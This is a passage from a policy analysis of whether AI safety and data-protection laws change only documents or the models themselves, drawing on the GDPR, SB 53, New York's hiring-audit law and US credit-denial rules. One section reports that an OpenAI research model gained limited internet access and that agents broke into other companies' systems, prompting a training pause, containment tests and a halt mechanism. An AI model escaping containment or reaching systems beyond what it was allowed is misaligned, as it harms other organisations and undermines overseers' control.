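The same month, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards were not ready, as *TIME* reported. Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company would achieve little while competitors carried on. Competition therefore explains the change better than a wish to avoid $1 million fines. SB 53 did not prevent the revision, because it only requires a developer that weakens its framework to publish the new version and justify the change.

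### Changes to training and release

Developers had changed releases for safety reasons before these laws applied. In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with extra filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons, and with tighter security for the weights. Anthropic's own policy required stronger safeguards for models that reached a certain threshold, and the company could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached it. The filters are a level 2 change, and their cause is well documented because of this policy. No safety law yet required Anthropic to follow it.

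The largest documented change to training was at OpenAI. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. *Axios* reported that OpenAI had announced on 18 August a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour.

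When training resumed, frontier models no longer trained with live internet access. This is a level 3 change because it alters the environment in which the models learn. OpenAI's strongest models now also test the containment continually, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These measures do not alter the model's weights. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. It added reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release. A safety case is a level 1 document unless a weak one stops a model from moving to the next stage.

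A lawyer at OpenAI could have cited either of two legal duties as a reason for the pause. SB 53 required OpenAI to have and follow a framework for risks from models used inside the company, including models that get around oversight. As a signatory of the Code of Practice, OpenAI had also agreed to continue developing a model only if the risks were acceptable.

There is little sign that either duty was decisive. Neither requires a pause after a containment failure, and no regulator is publicly known to have ordered one. Euronews reported the AI Office's inquiry two weeks after the pause ended. OpenAI also had strong reasons to stop regardless of the law, because continuing could have let a model reach other companies' systems again, and break-ins by its agents were already public. California's maximum fine of $1 million is probably tiny next to the cost of leaving that much computing capacity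 idle for eleven days. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover is not tiny by that measure, and the Commission had gained the power to impose it only seven weeks earlier.

The law may still have made the decision easier or the new procedures more formal. OpenAI's internal messages from September would be the best evidence of this. The Commission could request such records if it opens its investigation.

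## Whether the record predicts paperwork or changed models

The GDPR has applied for more than eight years, but regulators gained the power to enforce the main AI safety laws only in 2026. Anyone forecasting what the safety laws will do therefore has good reason to look at the older one. A pessimist could argue as follows:

1. Data protection law changed documents, data handling and product features far more than model internals.
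2. It had this limited effect because its principles came without technical tests, authorities enforced it slowly and separately, regulators could not see inside models, and retraining was expensive.
3. AI safety law has the same four weaknesses.
4. AI safety law will therefore mostly produce documents.

This argument by analogy works only if the two laws share whatever caused the first result. Both use risk assessments and fines, for example, but that similarity matters only if it helps explain why models stayed the same.

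### What the GDPR did and did not change

The effect on documents is the easiest to confirm. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) credits the GDPR with measurable changes in what companies write about data retention, legal grounds and users' rights of access. Developers of language models still use the GDPR's vocabulary. The paper found only faint traces of the AI Act, which only Mistral, a French company, mentioned. That is weak evidence about the Act, because companies would not normally describe tests for dangerous capabilities in a privacy policy, and the duties on general-purpose models had applied for only about three months.

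Two findings count against the claim that models barely changed. After 2018, European firms stored about a quarter less data than comparable American firms, and patent applicants with more business in the EU shifted towards AI that needs less data. But the data that European firms didn't store may have been unrelated to machine learning, and the shift in patents was only 1% to 2%.

A bigger problem is that outsiders can read documents but can rarely inspect training. Suppose 100 companies rewrote their privacy notices and 50 changed their training data. If researchers detected 95% of the new notices but only 10% of the training changes, they would find 95 new notices and 5 training changes. They would conclude that the law changed notices 19 times as often as training, when the true ratio was two to one. Interviews make such a large error less likely. Developers who knew their own systems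 described few changes to training or models to Hopkins and Booth, and later to Klymenko and colleagues.

Even so, the record does not fully support the forecast. The GDPR also produced objection forms, reject buttons, output filters and human reviews, which are all level 2 changes. If safety law follows the same pattern, the pessimist should expect documents and safeguards around the model, such as filters, access controls and procedures for stopping it. This is most worrying when developers publish their weights, because users can remove a filter.

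### Why the law stopped short of the model

The argument's four explanations are not equally good, and the cost of retraining is the easiest to check because models differ so much in size. If cost were the main obstacle, companies with small models would have changed them, and only developers of large models would have held back. The bank could retrain its credit model in minutes. Yet none of Hopkins and Booth's interviewees, who worked outside the largest technology companies, had considered whether a deletion request should affect a trained model. Cost helps explain why no authority has ordered a developer to destroy a large language model, but not why small models stayed the same.

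Regulators' inability to see inside models also explains less than one might expect. Four European authorities understood Clearview's face search well enough to fine the company, but their orders did not address the network behind it. Better access would help regulators most with hidden problems, such as a model having memorised private details.

Slow and divided enforcement weakened the GDPR. *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, 2025), a Stanford student paper, describes how Meta changed its terms of service shortly before the GDPR took effect, then claimed that its contract with users allowed it to use their data for targeted advertising. The Irish authority at first accepted this. Other authorities objected that it "reduces the GDPR to a pro forma instrument", and the EDPB overruled the Irish position. Ireland announced fines of €390 million in January 2023, more than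 four and a half years after the change. But faster enforcement alone does not change models. Italy's order against OpenAI came only ten days after the ChatGPT data breach, but it did not require a change to GPT-4.

The lack of technical tests has the best support of the four. Companies responded fastest when a regulator named a change and could easily check it. Google added its reject button within about three months of the French fine, and OpenAI made most of the changes on Italy's list in 17 days. The American orders to destroy models also specified what companies had to destroy. Nobody gave developers a comparable instruction about how much personal data they may use to train a language model. *Statutory Obsolescence in the Age of Innovation* (G'sell, 2025) argues more generally that the GDPR's rules on lawful processing, accuracy and erasure are difficult or even impossible to apply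 to generative AI, and that broad laws based on principles can quickly become inadequate when technology changes fast.

### Whether lawmakers wanted different models

Another explanation is that lawmakers never asked for different models. Wolff, Lehr and Yoo (2024), in *Lessons from GDPR for AI Policymaking*, write that the GDPR regulates data as an input, while the draft AI Act dealt with the uses of what AI produces. That would explain why the GDPR left most model weights unchanged, and it would make the GDPR's record a poor guide to a law that regulates what models do.

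The GDPR's makers mainly wanted to protect personal data, but its rules on erasure, minimisation and data protection by design would all affect models if regulators read them strictly. No European authority is publicly known to have used its power to order a model's deletion, and safety regulators could be just as reluctant to use their own powers.

The same objection applies to the safety laws. SB 53 aims to prevent deaths and large losses, and a developer can comply without choosing a particular type of model or training method. If safety law doesn't lead developers to change model weights, that may be because a filter was enough, not because the law failed. Counting changes to model internals is therefore a poor test of whether a law prevents disasters, though it is a fair test of how much the law changes the models themselves.

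Wolff and colleagues expected the GDPR to be easier to enforce against AI developers than the AI Act, because an authority would only have to show that a developer had trained on personal data without a legal ground. Under the AI Act, it was unclear what would prove that a developer had done too little about risk. They also thought that legitimate interest was essentially unavailable to developers of general-purpose models. Since then, the EDPB has accepted that developers can rely on it, a Cologne court has allowed Meta to do so, and a Rome court has annulled the only fine in Europe that dealt with training a language model. If the GDPR was this hard to enforce, the prospects for the AI Act look worse. However, Wolff and colleagues were writing about a draft of the Act, before experts had drawn up the safety code that now sets out what developers should measure.

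### How much safety law resembles the GDPR

Safety law, like the GDPR, relies on companies' own judgement. Wolff and colleagues criticised the draft AI Act for letting companies define their own standards for reducing risk, which they considered a broad weakness. They suspected that regulators had left this to the companies because they feared they lacked the expertise. California and New York rely on companies even more, since a developer there is held mainly to the promises in its own framework. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) had already warned that some provisions of the first draft might be "largely ineffective" and raised significant concerns about its enforcement regime. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) criticises the AI Act for setting no tangible thresholds for how transparent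 a high-risk system must be, which could leave the bank's credit model in the same position as under the GDPR.

Companies may also bring their GDPR habits to the AI Act. Bloomberg Government's *Europe’s Landmark Privacy Law Gives Companies a Playbook for AI* (2025) reported that many had prepared for the AI Act without overhauling their processes, because they already had GDPR compliance programmes. Keith Enright, formerly Google's chief privacy officer, said that this work had given companies many of the tools they needed. Reusing a programme saves money, but a team that wrote its GDPR assessments after engineers had settled the design may well do the same under the AI Act.

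Other features of safety law are new, and some of them could make a large difference.

Nearly every business with customer records is a controller under the GDPR, but the EU safety code's lead drafters assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. If they are right, a safety unit of 100 staff would have between 7 and 20 people for each company.

Zhou points out that national authorities will enforce most of the AI Act, so the GDPR's inconsistencies may recur, but that only the AI Office can enforce the rules for general-purpose models. A developer therefore cannot escape a case under those rules by opening a subsidiary in another country, the way OpenAI escaped one in Rome. In the United States, enforcement remains divided among state attorneys general.

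Data protection authorities have mostly relied on documents, but the Commission can now test models directly. No such tests are publicly known, and nobody can yet say how well this approach will work.

A test can measure whether a model helps untrained people complete dangerous laboratory tasks, though the result can be uncertain. Suppose 50 volunteers each attempt one task with the model's help and 15 succeed, a rate of 30%. The standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 43%. If the developer's limit is 40%, this test can't show whether the model is below it. With 500 volunteers and the same success rate, the range would be 26% to 34%, entirely below the limit. A regulator could demand a larger test, but it would have no similar way to settle what data is "necessary".

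Training a large model from scratch costs far more than retraining a credit model, which supports the pessimist. But developers usually fine-tune a model several times before release, partly to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. A safety rule can therefore lead to a level 4 change at a small fraction of the original training cost. Anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away, so this change protects least when a developer publishes them.

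*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which examines whether companies apply European rules worldwide, gives another reason for caution about the analogy. The GDPR may be a poor guide to other AI rules because it covers any website that serves Europeans, so a website must comply for its European visitors or block them. Whether a company complies only in Europe or worldwide also affects whether a safety rule changes the model itself. A developer can switch on a filter for European users only, but changing the training means changing the model for everyone or paying to maintain two. A company that wants to limit the effect of a European rule will therefore prefer the filter.

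### New York City's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use software to choose whom to hire or promote to have an independent auditor check it every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor compares the treatment of groups defined by sex and race. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. American regulators generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 does not require a minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might face a claim under other laws.

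For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices to applicants (3%). The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if it replaces or substantially assists human decisions, for instance because its score counts for more than any other criterion. Employers judge this themselves, so two companies can use identical software and only one may need an audit. The researchers use "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, is exempt or has no such software.

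Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for every public audit up to November 2024 and found 116, which covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. According to an industry report, more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant-tracking software, though the law does not cover all of it. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8.

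Many of the better ratios are uncertain because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the auditor in the example above also has 50 applicants whose sex is unknown. If they were all women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 40/150, or 0.27. If the tool advanced them, it would be 90/150, or 0.60. The impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. When Gerchick and colleagues applied this extreme assumption to the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28%. Some auditors also used invented data, including scores from a random number generator.

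Enforcement was weak too. The city's consumer protection department relied on complaints, and in 2025 Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action. That December the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and its inaccurate reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The maximum penalty for each violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. An employer with a bad result might prefer risking that penalty to publishing evidence for a discrimination lawsuit that could cost much more.

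Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reported that some employers stopped using the tools altogether in response to the law, even without enforcement. That is a larger step than publishing a document, but it does not change the software for anyone else. The vendors that train most of these models have no duties under the law, and none of this research identifies a vendor that changed its model because of an audit. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

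Illinois's audits of frontier developers, due from 2028, avoid some of these faults. Computing power and revenue determine which companies the law covers, so a developer has less room to decide that it is exempt, and the auditor examines the company that built the model rather than one of its customers. But the developer writes the framework that the auditor checks, so the audits have no fixed limit on how dangerous a model may be. A separate Illinois law is closer to a ban. Since January 2026 it has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), so an employer cannot comply just by publishing a bad ratio.

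### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

A much older rule in the United States changed the models themselves more. Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976 to require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, lawmakers wanted an applicant to learn, for example, that she had not lived in the area long enough or already had too much debt.

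The rule is far more specific than the GDPR's "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) explains that the reasons must be specific, accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered and include every principal one. A related law on credit reports limits the list of key factors behind a score to four, in order of importance, according to *Predictive Models with Explanatory Concepts* (2019). An engineer can treat these requirements almost as a specification, because the model must yield a short ranked list of reasons for each applicant. The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, according to *Providing adverse action notices when using AI/ML models*, published by the CFPB, the American consumer finance regulator.

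A list of reasons for denying credit can mislead if the model scores applicants in unexpected ways. In 1980 the law professor Winnie Taylor described a real scoring system that gave applicants 39 points if they had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 points for between six months and about a year and a half, and 27 points for the next two years. An applicant who had lived there for a year and was told she was denied because of "length of residence" would naturally wait before applying again, but waiting another year would lower her score by three points.

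In *Modeling in plain English* (2013), a post on her blog mathbabe, the data scientist Cathy O'Neil concluded that credit card companies must be using simple models, probably decision trees, because they have to give reasons for refusing applicants. She inferred this from the rule, not from evidence of what companies did. European lenders used simple models without the American rule, so the card companies may have had other reasons too.

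The best evidence comes from the credit agency Equifax. Equifax's *How Neural Network Models Put Financial Services Within Reach* states that neural networks could not produce the required reasons until its data scientists learned to constrain them. A common constraint of this kind is that a score may only move in one direction as an input rises. In a small network with hidden units j, the effect of one more missed payment m on the score is roughly

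∂score/∂m = Σⱼ vⱼ · g′ⱼ · wⱼ,

where wⱼ is the weight from missed payments to unit j, vⱼ is the weight from that unit to the score, and g′ⱼ is the slope of the unit's response, which is never negative for the usual choices. If the training program allows no wⱼ above zero and no vⱼ below zero, every term in the sum is zero or negative, so another missed payment can never improve the score. With the same kind of constraint on residence, Taylor's applicant could not lose points by waiting.

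This is a level 4 change with a stated legal cause, which is more than anyone has shown for explanations under the GDPR. Equifax was advertising a product, so it had reason to exaggerate how new its technique was. But the legal motive is believable because the required reasons make the product useful to American lenders.

But the rule did not keep credit models simple. According to FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), machine learning models were determining the outcome of hundreds of thousands of American credit applications every week. Lenders can constrain a model in advance, as Equifax did, or explain an unconstrained model afterwards. FinRegLab, a nonprofit whose project was partly funded by JPMorgan Chase, found that some tools for explaining models afterwards gave reliable information, but none was best for every task. In May 2022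 the regulator said that lenders could not use complex algorithms if this left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022). It also warned that explanations based on approximate models might not be accurate enough.

Researchers have not agreed on how to test whether an explanation is accurate. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose the bank's model refuses anyone with many missed payments or high debts, and an applicant has both. Her letter gives only missed payments as the reason. One of these measures keeps the stated reason and replaces everything else with average values. The model still refuses her, so the letter counts as accurate. Another replaces only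 the stated reason with an average value. The model still refuses her because of her debts, so the letter counts as inaccurate. The second measure is more useful to an applicant who plans to pay on time and apply again.

The notices also may not help many people. Analysts cited in *Five policy uses* argue that consumers can rarely act on them. Even a rule specific enough to change how engineers build a model can therefore fall short of its purpose.

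### What each type of rule can change

The safety laws combine several types of rule, so the GDPR's record supports a different forecast for each. An outright ban is among the strictest, but its effect on models depends on what it prohibits. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists the Act's prohibited practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation and untargeted scraping of facial images. Most of these are uses of a system or ways of collecting data. A company can stop using a system for social scoring and keep the model for something else. If a law instead banned models that can help design a biological weapon, the developer of a downloadable model could not rely on a filter and would have to change the model's training data or weights. None of the safety laws in California, New York or Illinois directly imposes such a ban.

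The table gives the levels each type of rule has reached and the levels one might expect from its use in safety law. The expected levels are judgements based on the cases, not measurements.

| Type of rule | Levels reached so far | Levels to expect in safety law | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a document | 1, as with privacy notices and safety frameworks | 1, or higher if the law enforces a specific promise | Strong for level 1, very little for anything higher |
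| Assess risks | 1 and 2, as with SURF's assessment of Copilot | 1 and 2, or a delayed release | Moderate, because companies keep most assessments private |
| Hire an auditor | 1, and some New York employers dropped their tools | 1 and 2, or higher if the auditor can test the model against a fixed limit | Moderate for hiring tools, none yet for frontier models |
| Meet a test | 2 for cookie buttons, 4 for Equifax's neural networks | 2 to 4, depending on what the test measures | Strong for cookie buttons, limited for credit models because it rests on Equifax's account |
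| Forbid an ability | Little evidence, because most existing bans cover uses | 2 if the developer runs the model, 3 or 4 if it publishes the weights | Weak, and mostly reasoning from how filters work |
| Delete a model | 4, in the American settlements | 4 for small or outdated models, rarely for the most expensive ones | Strong that regulators ordered it, weak that it would work against a large developer |
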